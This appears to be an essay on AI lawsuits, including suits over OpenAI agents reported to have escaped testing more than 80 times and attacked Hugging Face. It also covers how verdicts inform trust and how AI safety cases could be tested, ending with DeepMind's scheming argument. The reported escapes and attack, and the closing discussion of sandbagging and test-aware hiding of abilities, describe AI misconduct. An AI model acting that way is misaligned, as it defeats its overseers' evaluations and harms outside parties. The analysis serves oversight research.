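### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

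The groups first have to show that they may sue. Under California's unfair-competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from advanced AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar theory in 2024, when doctors' groups challenged an abortion drug. California's Supreme Court had accepted a similar theory in 2023, in a case about a health insurer, which gives the groups a good reason to sue in state court.

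The request for a halt faces other problems. California judges can decline to apply this law when a case would require them to decide complex policy questions that belong to legislators or regulators. If the groups ask for an order before trial, they would normally have to post a bond to cover the companies' losses if the order turned out to be wrong. No charity could cover the losses of five such companies. The state's own suit does not face this problem because California exempts public bodies from the bond requirement.

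Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Plaintiffs made a similar request in a 2023 privacy suit, asking a federal court to freeze development of OpenAI's products until the company had, among other things, set up an independent council to approve their uses, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*.

### California's suit and the subpoena

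California sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did, and asked for less. The state wants OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports, and to give up any profits from the practices the state calls unlawful. It does not ask the court to end development.

The state's best claim is probably that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, and then missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. This claim is about OpenAI's process, so nobody has to predict what a future model will do. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, it would have trouble explaining why the victim had to tell it about the attack.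 The state must still prove what OpenAI said and how readers would have understood it. The state may also be able to rely on violations of other laws, potentially including SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

The nuisance claim is less predictable. California has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, and courts disagree about how broadly this old doctrine applies. California's courts allowed its use against companies that had promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment. More recently, New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance order against Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

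The size of the penalty depends on how many violations the court counts. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. In New Mexico, a jury counted 75,000 violations by Meta and imposed $375 million in penalties.

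The figure of 80 also shows how much the state depends on the company for information. California subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state says OpenAI sent back public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In October, OpenAI said it would provide information about the attack and its response, and that it had notified affected organisations and published its findings (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

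No judge has decided who is right about the subpoena. Without the underlying records, California cannot tell whether the 80 incidents were mostly trivial or whether OpenAI's monitoring missed hundreds more. If the suit survives a motion to dismiss, discovery should give the state another way to find out.

OpenAI says that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a good argument for regulating the whole industry, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading.

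### What a developer's warnings prove

All these plaintiffs quote the developers' own statements against them. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that Florida wrote that OpenAI had "publicly endorsed" an injunction. Florida based this partly on Altman telling the United Nations that companies should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that humans can control them. But Altman was calling for a standard that would also bind his competitors, and an order against OpenAI alone would let them continue while OpenAI waited.

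The hearsay rule generally does not stop a plaintiff from using the other side's own statements, so plaintiffs will probably have more trouble with what the statements prove than with getting them admitted. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies quote Altman saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but he said it the year OpenAI was founded, about a technology that did not yet exist. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Lawyers include even remote dangers in such warnings to protect the company if something goes wrong, but this one may still help the plaintiffs show that money would be an inadequate remedy.

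Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. This is only one man's estimate, and he didn't say that any particular model would cause the disaster, or when. Suppose the 25% covers twenty years with the same risk each year, and that each of the five defendants accounts for a fifth of it. The chance that one defendant causes the disaster in a given year is then about 0.3%, or 1 in 350. No judge would call that "likely" under *Winter*. But if a year's halt cost $100 billion and the disaster would cost Posner's $600 trillion, the halt would break even at a chance of 1 in 6,000. The cost-benefit calculation therefore favors a halt that the ordinary legal test would refuse.

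The warnings are much better evidence of what the companies knew. If a company said for years that its models might attack other people's computers, it can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. That matters for negligence and punitive damages. Warnings can also contradict a company's assurances, for example if it tells researchers that its monitoring has gaps but tells customers that it doesn't.

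Using a company's published warnings against it creates a bad incentive, because a company that published nothing about the dangers would give its opponents less to quote. When a company fixes a problem after an accident, plaintiffs generally cannot use the repair to prove fault. No similar rule covers warnings, and a broad one would also shield companies that knew about a danger and went ahead anyway.

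The incidents are stronger evidence than the quotations. In *Lyons*, the plaintiff lost because he could not show that the police would choke him again. OpenAI has reported more than 80 losses of control, so a plaintiff could plausibly show that another will occur. But judges usually tailor an injunction to the harm the plaintiff has proved. Repeated escapes from a testing environment justify an order to build a better one, but they are much weaker grounds for a ban on new models, which rests on the possibility of a far worse event that has never happened.

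### Whether one state can govern development elsewhere

A court with authority over a company can order it to act outside the state and punish it for refusing, but it is doubtful that Florida's law lets a judge do so here. Tom's Hardware points out that the provision the state cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. The US Constitution also limits a state's power to regulate conduct that takes place entirely outside its borders, though the Supreme Court read that limit narrowly in 2023, when it upheld California's rules for pork raised in other states.

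A Florida judge could clearly stop OpenAI from telling Floridians in its advertising that ChatGPT is safe. Stopping the company from training a model in another state would go much further, and the judge would need to explain how that training affects people in Florida. One answer is that an escaped agent can attack a computer anywhere. But by that reasoning, every state could set its own conditions for training, and all developers would have to meet the strictest ones.

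The suits in San Francisco mostly avoid this problem because four of the five developers have their headquarters in or near the city. A company could still train its models in data centres elsewhere, and an order against five American developers would not bind a Chinese one. Wagner planned to stop CERN by cutting off its American suppliers, and plaintiffs could try the same against AI companies, which rent computing power and buy chips from others. But a supplier would have a strong defence unless it knew of a specific danger and had some control over it.

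### Whether a ruling could come in time

Florida sued on June 1. The case then spent more than two months in federal court while the parties argued about which court should hear it. The attack on Hugging Face, the most important evidence in the state's motion, happened after Florida sued. By mid-November, seven weeks after asking for a temporary order, the state still had no ruling.

At that speed, an order about a particular model would probably arrive after the developer had finished training it, and perhaps after the developer had replaced it. The appeals court gave the collider's opponents a final answer when the machine was already running. Temporary orders are meant to avoid this, but judges are most willing to grant them when they are narrow and impose little burden, like the suspension of one ChatGPT account. A halt to a company's main research would be broad and burdensome.

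OpenAI's own pause makes an emergency order look less urgent, since the company has already stopped some of what Florida wants to stop. But a defendant usually cannot end a case just by stopping voluntarily, because it could start again after the case is dismissed. OpenAI had paused twice in less than three months, and it decides for itself when to resume.

An order about a company's practices would last longer than one about a single model. If a judge required OpenAI to monitor every training run and report every escape, the duty would also cover later models. California's request is closest to this kind of order. The judge would need someone with enough access and technical skill to check compliance, and would have to update the order as new models escaped in new ways.

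## How winning and losing changes who is believed

Florida could win or lose its emergency motion against OpenAI without anyone learning much about whether the company's models are safe. A ruling's legal force is what it obliges people to do, its accuracy is whether the adjudicator got the facts right, and its effect on belief is what other people conclude from it, including which companies, officials and critics they trust afterwards.

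A judgment can be legally binding for years despite being wrong, and its correction can take years more to affect public opinion. The 2007 judgment against Lee Castleton bankrupted him, but its conclusion about Horizon was wrong. Mr Justice Fraser later corrected that conclusion, and the public outcry came long afterwards.

### What a verdict should tell an outsider

People who have studied the evidence in a case can judge it for themselves. Everyone else has to treat the verdict as a piece of evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the same verdict would have been if the safety claim were false. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

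odds after the verdict = odds before × P(verdict if the claim is true) / P(verdict if the claim is false)

The fraction is a likelihood ratio, the same kind of number that TrueAllele calculates for DNA. Suppose an outsider thinks it is 50% likely that Ana Ruiz's car reliably detects parked trucks, and then hears that the carmaker has won at trial. With invented figures:

| What Ruiz could examine | Carmaker wins if the claim is true | Carmaker wins if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability the claim is true, after the win |
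|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, tests and software | 90% | 15% | 6 | 86% |
| Almost nothing | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 53% |

In the second row, the carmaker would probably have won whether or not the software worked, so its victory should barely change anyone's mind.

A loss for the carmaker would be more informative than a win. On the same figures, the probability that the claim is true would fall to about 11% after full disclosure but only to 25% after almost none, because challengers with so little evidence rarely win even when the claim is false. This holds only if jurors seldom rule against a company whose claim is true. If they did so in 15% of such cases because they disliked the company, a loss after little disclosure would be as likely for a true claim as for a false one, and an outsider could learn nothing from it.

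Several verdicts can be much stronger evidence than one if they are independent. If two independent wins each have a likelihood ratio of 6, their combined ratio is 36, which would raise a probability of 50% to 97%. But the second verdict adds little if both juries heard the same experts discuss the same incomplete logs.

The calculation also assumes that the jury decided whether the software worked. If the jury decided only that Ruiz was looking at her phone, the ratio is close to 1. The size of an award is also a poor guide, because it depends heavily on how badly the plaintiff was hurt.

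### Why tried cases are unusual

Even if every verdict were correct, a developer's record at trial could give a false picture of its product, because the parties choose which disputes to try. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, built the best-known model of that choice. Each side estimates how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard, and each makes some error. They go to trial if

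Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J.

Pp and Pd are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the amount in dispute. If Ruiz's claim is worth $10 million and a trial would cost $2 million more than a settlement, the case goes to trial only if she rates her chances more than 20 percentage points higher than the carmaker does. If the logs make it clear that the car did not respond to the truck, she might estimate 95% and the carmaker 90%, so they settle. If the logs are ambiguous, she might estimate 65% and the carmaker 35%, so they go to trial.

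Close cases are more likely to reach a jury because the same disagreement about the facts creates a wider gap between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. In an example from Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, that gap is 34 percentage points in a close case but only about 2 in a one-sided case. Priest and Klein predicted that if both sides have the same amount at stake, the share of trials plaintiffs win will approach 50% as the parties get better at predicting results, whatever the legal standard.

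Later models don't assume that both sides are equally well informed. A developer usually knows more than the plaintiff about how its product fails, so it can settle the claims it expects to lose. Suppose 100 people sue, and 60 have sound claims. The developer settles 50 of the sound claims and 10 of the weak ones, which leaves 10 sound and 30 weak claims for trial. If every jury decides correctly, the developer wins 75% of its trials, although most of the people who sued it had sound claims.

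In malpractice insurers' files, weaker claims were more likely to go to trial. Klerman and Lee report that 10% of the claims involving a medical error did so, against 23% of those without one. Stronger cases can also be the ones more likely to go to trial. In the thirteenth century, judges began asking juries for verdicts in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. The juries found 37% of those defendants guilty, compared with 82% in the cases that had not settled. An outsider who knows only that a case went to trial can't assume that it was weaker or stronger than the ones that settled.

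The main contrary evidence comes from New York. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe There Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, used lawyers' closing statements to compare settlements with court judgments, and found that the average amounts were very close. The selection effect may therefore be small in some kinds of case.

The evidence supports the 50% prediction less well than the idea behind it, and nearly all studies find some other win rate. Priest and Klein also assumed that 99% of American cases settled, because only about 1% reached trial. But judges end many cases before trial, and Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at around two-thirds.

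Win rates can still be informative. Researchers expected workers to bring weaker discrimination suits during recessions, when new jobs are scarce, and plaintiffs did win a smaller share of trials in those years. Gelbach (2016) is more doubtful about using win rates to measure changes in the law, because selection complicates the comparison. A sudden change in how often an AI developer loses would be worth investigating, but its win rate would not show how often its product hurts people.

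### A settlement in place of a finding

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after forming a close relationship with one of the chatbots. She alleged that the company had done too little to prevent this and had not responded adequately when he wrote about self-harm.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She was also "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was speech, according to the Free Speech Center. These rulings were legally important, but she made them on a motion to dismiss, so they are not evidence that the app was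 dangerous. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warned that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope.

In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with the company, its two founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases and that the terms were not immediately available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case.

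Even a published sum would have been hard to interpret. A company with a 10% chance of losing $100 million, and $5 million in trial costs, should be willing to pay up to $15 million to settle. So should a company with the same costs and a 50% chance of losing $20 million. The second company has a much weaker case, but an outsider who sees only a $15 million payment can't tell which company made it.

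A settlement can also change what critics say. About a week after the announcement, the law centre that had represented the families joined Character.AI in a statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers. The company had made a real change the previous autumn, when it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. But outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers would have praised it without a settlement. Neither Garcia's allegations nor those that Meta settled with the states have been proved or disproved.

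### OpenAI's win over Elon Musk

Musk invested $38 million in OpenAI in its early years and later accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. He wanted more than $100 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm and the removal of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors unanimously decided that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

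The verdict in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is no evidence about the safety of the company's models, because whether Musk missed a deadline doesn't depend on how the models behave. The judge had made clear early on that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. The jurors didn't have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, and they deliberated for less than two hours.

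An outsider could learn more from the testimony. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former board members, were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. His truthfulness matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the company's assurances, but the jury made no finding on it. Carl Tobias, a law professor, predicted that so much "dirty laundry" might damage reputations. OpenAI may therefore have lost some credibility despite winning the case.

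### Roundup: one weedkiller, many answers

Roundup's original active ingredient, glyphosate, is the most widely used herbicide in the world. About 200,000 people have brought claims over it against Bayer, which bought Roundup's manufacturer, Monsanto, in 2018. Many say it gave them non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Only a couple of dozen cases have gone to juries, according to WFTV's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*, or roughly 1 claim in 8,000.

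Expert bodies disagree about glyphosate. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people when used as directed. They disagree partly because they answer different questions. The cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the EPA also considers how much of it people are exposed to. Jurors answer a third question, whether the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup caused one person's illness. A dozen juries have decided that it did, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

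Juries also disagreed with one another, and different questions can't explain that. Bayer's *Managing the Roundup™ Litigation* lists nine wins in a row between October 2021 and September 2023. The company then lost five trials before the end of 2023, with awards from $1.25 million to more than $1.5 billion, though judges later cut some of them. If each trial were a coin toss, the chance of winning nine particular trials would be 1 in 512. The scientific evidence did not reverse that autumn, so the plaintiffs, lawyers and courts probably had a lot to do with these runs.

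In September 2024 Monsanto announced its 14th favourable outcome in 20 trials and said this validated its strategy. The count leaves out earlier losses and more than 100,000 claims the company had paid to settle. Over the whole litigation, plaintiffs have won roughly half the jury trials, about what Priest and Klein would predict. That may be a coincidence, but either way the win rate does not measure the probability that glyphosate causes cancer.

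An Australian ruling from July 2024 is probably better evidence on the general question. By Bayer's account, a neutral scientific expert helped the federal judge, and the parties' experts met to discuss the science. The judge concluded in a 322-page opinion that the weight of the evidence did not support a link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Bayer has a reason to publicise this ruling, but other scientists can check the judge's reasoning.

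The most powerful ruling on Roundup was about federal labelling law and left open whether the herbicide causes cancer. John Durnell, who developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after using Roundup for two decades, had won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury because the label carried no cancer warning. On June 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. Federal law forbids states to impose their own, different labelling requirements, and the EPA had approved Roundup's label without a warning. The majority wrote that people with new information can petition the EPA, according to Coastal Review's *Supreme Court sides with herbicide maker in lymphoma case* (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, thought that a court should still be able to find an EPA-approved label inadequate under the same federal standard.

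The decision in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* was a victory for the EPA's authority over labels, and the Court would have read the law the same way if the EPA had misjudged the science. Ebner (2026) nonetheless called it "a significant victory for sound science". The Regulatory Review points out that the ruling depended on one provision of one statute and left plaintiffs free to sue on other grounds.

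A Missouri jury heard such a case in October and unanimously found for Monsanto on design, fraud and negligence, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026). Unlike *Durnell*, that was a verdict on evidence about the product. In November a Missouri judge approved a settlement worth up to $7.25 billion, in which Bayer admits no liability, according to RTTNews' *Court Approves Roundup Settlement As Bayers Advances Strategy To Contain Litigation* (2026). Bayer has also replaced glyphosate in the Roundup it sells to American households, and says it did so only to reduce the risk of lawsuits. Customers could easily take the change as an admission that glyphosate is dangerous. The EPA is now updating its assessment to include newer studies, and customers should learn more about cancer from that assessment than from the settlement.

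### What happens to share prices

Economists have tried to measure reputational damage with event studies. They compare a company's share price after some news with the price they would expect from the movement of the rest of the market, and add up the unexplained loss in value. They then subtract the expected fines, damages and other direct costs. The remainder is their estimate of lost reputation, meaning the profit that investors expect the company to lose because customers, lenders and suppliers trust it less.

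*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examines all 585 federal enforcement actions for misreported accounts that began between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average when the news came out. The paper attributes 24.5% of that loss to investors correcting for the inflated accounts, 8.8% to legal penalties and 66.6% to damaged reputation. A company worth $1 billion would therefore lose $380 million, including about $33 million from penalties and $253 million from damaged reputation.

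Pollution has a very different effect. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly studied 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000, and Mirova, an asset manager, summarises their results:

| | Misreported accounts | Environmental violations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 585 | 478 |
| Average loss of market value | 38% | 0.62% |
| Share of the loss due to reputation | 66.6% | 20.5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

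The 20.5% excludes cases that first became public at settlement. Known penalties averaged 2.26% of the polluter's market value, more than enough to account for the loss.

The usual explanation is that fraud hurts the people a company does business with, who can demand better terms or leave, while pollution mostly hurts strangers. If the same holds for AI, a developer found to have deceived parents about its chatbot could lose customers, while one whose agents were found to have attacked another company's computers might lose little beyond the damages it pays. That would be worrying, because the gravest risks from advanced AI fall largely on people who never chose to use it. But many of a developer's customers might also fear being attacked, so the comparison with pollution may be too pessimistic.

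Product-safety suits are closer to the disputes over AI, but the evidence on them is weaker. Viscusi and Hersch (1990), in *The Market Response to Product Safety Litigation*, examined 29 suits and found that share prices fell more when the news was a court decision or involved bodily injury. Prince and Rubin (2002), in *The Effects of Product Liability Litigation on the Value of Firms*, studied car and drug companies. When someone sued, or when earlier news led to a suit, the company's value fell by about as much as the highest estimate of its direct costs. They concluded only that there "may" also be some effect on reputation.

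An earlier result for cars rested on 15 new suits and 29 other events. Govindaraj, Lee and Tinkelman (2007) re-examined those data and collected 144 new suits and 465 other events involving six carmakers. They found that share prices generally did not react significantly, except to the most extreme events. A typical suit may therefore do little to a large company's reputation, at least among investors.

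Prince and Rubin also found that a lawsuit against a carmaker lowered its rivals' value too, whereas one against a drug company raised its rivals' value. Investors may have thought that other cars shared the problem but that patients would switch to other drugs. It is hard to say which pattern AI would follow. A finding that ChatGPT had a particular defect might send users to a competitor, while a finding that nobody can reliably control such models would hurt the whole industry.

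### Who gains or loses trust

Share prices measure what investors expect, which is only loosely connected to whether people believe a developer's safety claims. A buyer may think a company lied and keep using its product because the alternatives are worse. Bayer's chief executive said the Roundup litigation had "impacted public trust", according to KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026), but his statement included no figures. To measure how a ruling affects trust, researchers would have to survey similar people before and after it, or tell randomly chosen groups about different rulings.

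A regulator can lose credibility through a lawsuit even when it isn't a party to the case. Each jury that blamed Roundup for someone's cancer cast some doubt on the EPA's judgment. *Durnell* then gave that judgment more legal force without adding any evidence for it. People who already trusted the agency may feel vindicated, while those who didn't may resent its power to keep a warning off the label. Share prices can't show which reaction is more common.

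Courts depend on losers accepting their decisions. Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" and promised to appeal. Most people who lose are probably less hostile if they think the process was fair. Tom Tyler, a psychologist, interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and questioned about half of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts, fair treatment affected their view of the authorities more than getting the result they wanted. But he studied people's own experiences, and someone who reads a headline about a chatbot trial knows very little about how fair it was.

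Outside evaluators have no legal powers, so their influence depends almost entirely on whether people trust their work. A judge might exclude a sound test because it doesn't fit the legal question, and the developer could then tell customers that a court had rejected the test. An evaluator on the winning side might also get credit for evidence the jury ignored. Both mistakes are easier to catch when the judge gives written reasons.

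Critics should lose credibility when an adjudicator examines their claim and finds it wrong. The families who blamed vaccines for autism presented paid experts over weeks of hearings and received a ruling on the science, so their defeat was strong evidence against their theory. Tamlyn Hunt's suit against OpenAI failed because he lacked standing, so its failure should not make anyone less worried about AI.

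## Whether an AI safety case could be tested in the same way

In most of the disputes so far, the developer had never set out its safety argument in one document, so the challenger had to piece it together from advertisements, manuals and emails before attacking it. A safety case would put the whole argument in writing beforehand, with the evidence for each step. Sam Altman seemed to want something similar when he called for an "extremely strong case" for human control before a company trains a model. Someone would have to decide whether a company had met that standard of proof.

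### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case. The scope is the setting in which the system is supposed to be safe. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a maximum yearly risk. The arguments break one large claim into smaller ones, and the evidence supports the smallest of these.

Suppose Ana Ruiz's carmaker had written a safety case. Its top claim might be that the car is safe enough to steer itself on motorways in daylight. A smaller claim would be that the software brakes for parked vehicles, and the evidence would be 5,000 runs on a test track. In its argument, the carmaker would have to explain why results from a track should hold on a real road. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the case. For example, the parked vehicles in the tests might all have been cars, with no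 trucks. The carmaker could respond with more tests or a narrower claim, or admit the doubt and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Buhl and colleagues say readers of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer therefore has the burden of proof, like a company applying for a nuclear licence.

Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s showed that a company could follow every design rule and still miss a danger that no rule covered. British nuclear sites must have them to be licensed. Britain extended the idea to offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Air traffic services and armed forces also use them in aviation. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.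 Critics say safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and to review.

### The Nimrod's safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had compiled the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser.

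Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated for the government, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had been the best chance to notice a dangerous design that was decades old. But the people involved assumed that the plane was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became paperwork to confirm that assumption. BAE left about 40% of the hazards on its list open and another 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading it properly.

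Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, written by the people who run the aircraft. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of reassurance.

Everyone who reviewed the Nimrod's safety case had a reason to want it finished. An opponent with access to BAE's list of hazards would surely have asked why so many were open. This is the best argument for a contested hearing, but a hearing can't examine a hazard that neither side has thought of.

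### The proposals for frontier AI

Two papers brought the idea to advanced AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. They recommended that reviewers of a safety case also hear a "risk case" for the opposite conclusion.

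In the process Buhl and colleagues described, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a company board or regulator decides. In their illustrative sketch, the model may have no more than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the same 1 in 10 million figure as its cutoff for a credible reactor accident.

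Later researchers have struggled to justify such numbers. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to quantify confidence in an argument about cyberattacks, though trying helped them improve the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, with a table of its defeaters. One unresolved defeater is that nobody had derived the top claim's target of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident anyone should be that RobotCorp would meet it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins argues that writers of AI safety cases should borrow more from industries that have used safety cases for decades.

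### DeepMind's argument in a hearing

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. In April 2026 Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had written it only as research. Even so, the two papers set out both sides of a dispute that an expert board could hear.

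DeepMind's argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it would also need basic situational awareness. Situational awareness means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings, such as whether someone is testing it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

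In a hearing, each part would become something for the board to decide:

| Part of the safety case | What it becomes | Could a board decide it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot cause severe harm by scheming | The disputed fact | Yes, once the terms are defined |
| The conclusion follows from the premises | Legal argument | Yes |
| Severe harm requires both abilities | Expert opinion | Largely, from past incidents |
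| The model failed the tests | Records and testimony | Yes |
| The tests measure the right abilities | Expert opinion | No accepted method |
| The model was trying to pass | Expert opinion | No accepted method |
| The results hold in real use | Expert opinion | No accepted method |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A policy choice | Only if someone has set a limit |

The board would have to begin with definitions. DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The safety case also covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. It was also unclear whether "the model" included any tools or long-term memory. A judge can fix such vagueness before trial,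 as Mr Justice Fraser did when he made the Post Office explain what "robust" meant.

DeepMind's expert would defend the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. The stealth part rested mostly on a comparison with employees, since ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging their companies. On cross-examination, the challenger's lawyer could ask about two incidents that the reviewers found. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In each case, a single bad change got past the usual checks without any stealth.

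The expert could point out that both incidents were accidents, that Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold, and that companies watch for sabotage in ways they don't watch for typing errors. But if an engineer can crash millions of computers by mistake, a model with the same access could presumably do it on purpose, and catching it afterwards would not undo the harm. A board could conclude from this evidence that DeepMind had not proved the premise.

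The challenger could easily check the test results by running the evaluations, which DeepMind released. Establishing what the results prove would be much harder. The reviewers thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model wasn't highly stealthy on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack that ability in real use. They reached the same view on situational awareness. Under *Joiner*, a judge could exclude an expert's testimony for this kind of gap between the evidence and the conclusion.

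The model might also have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers complained that DeepMind offered no proof that it hadn't. Sandbagging makes situational awareness particularly hard to test, because a model that could detect a test could hide that ability by failing it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. Training a model on a correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. An expert who testified that a model had not sandbagged would have trouble giving the court an error rate.

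### How much doubt is left

DeepMind's argument seems to have a safety margin, because it still works if the model has only one of the two abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is highly stealthy despite its test results, and a 10% chance that it is situationally aware. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both abilities is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

They are probably not independent. The RobotCorp safety case inherited DeepMind's argument, and one of its listed defeaters is that both claims rest on the same method of testing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has both abilities and hid them. The chance that it has both is then

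0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595,

or about 6%. If the board also thinks there is a 10% chance that severe harm doesn't require both abilities, the probability that the whole argument is sound is about 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.85.

An 85% probability that the argument is right would easily win a civil case, but it is far too low for Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which limits the total risk to below 1 in 10 million a year. With a 15% chance that the argument is wrong, the yearly risk if it is wrong would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million (0.0000001 / 0.15). DeepMind argues only that the model lacks the abilities, so its argument doesn't cover the risk if the model has them.

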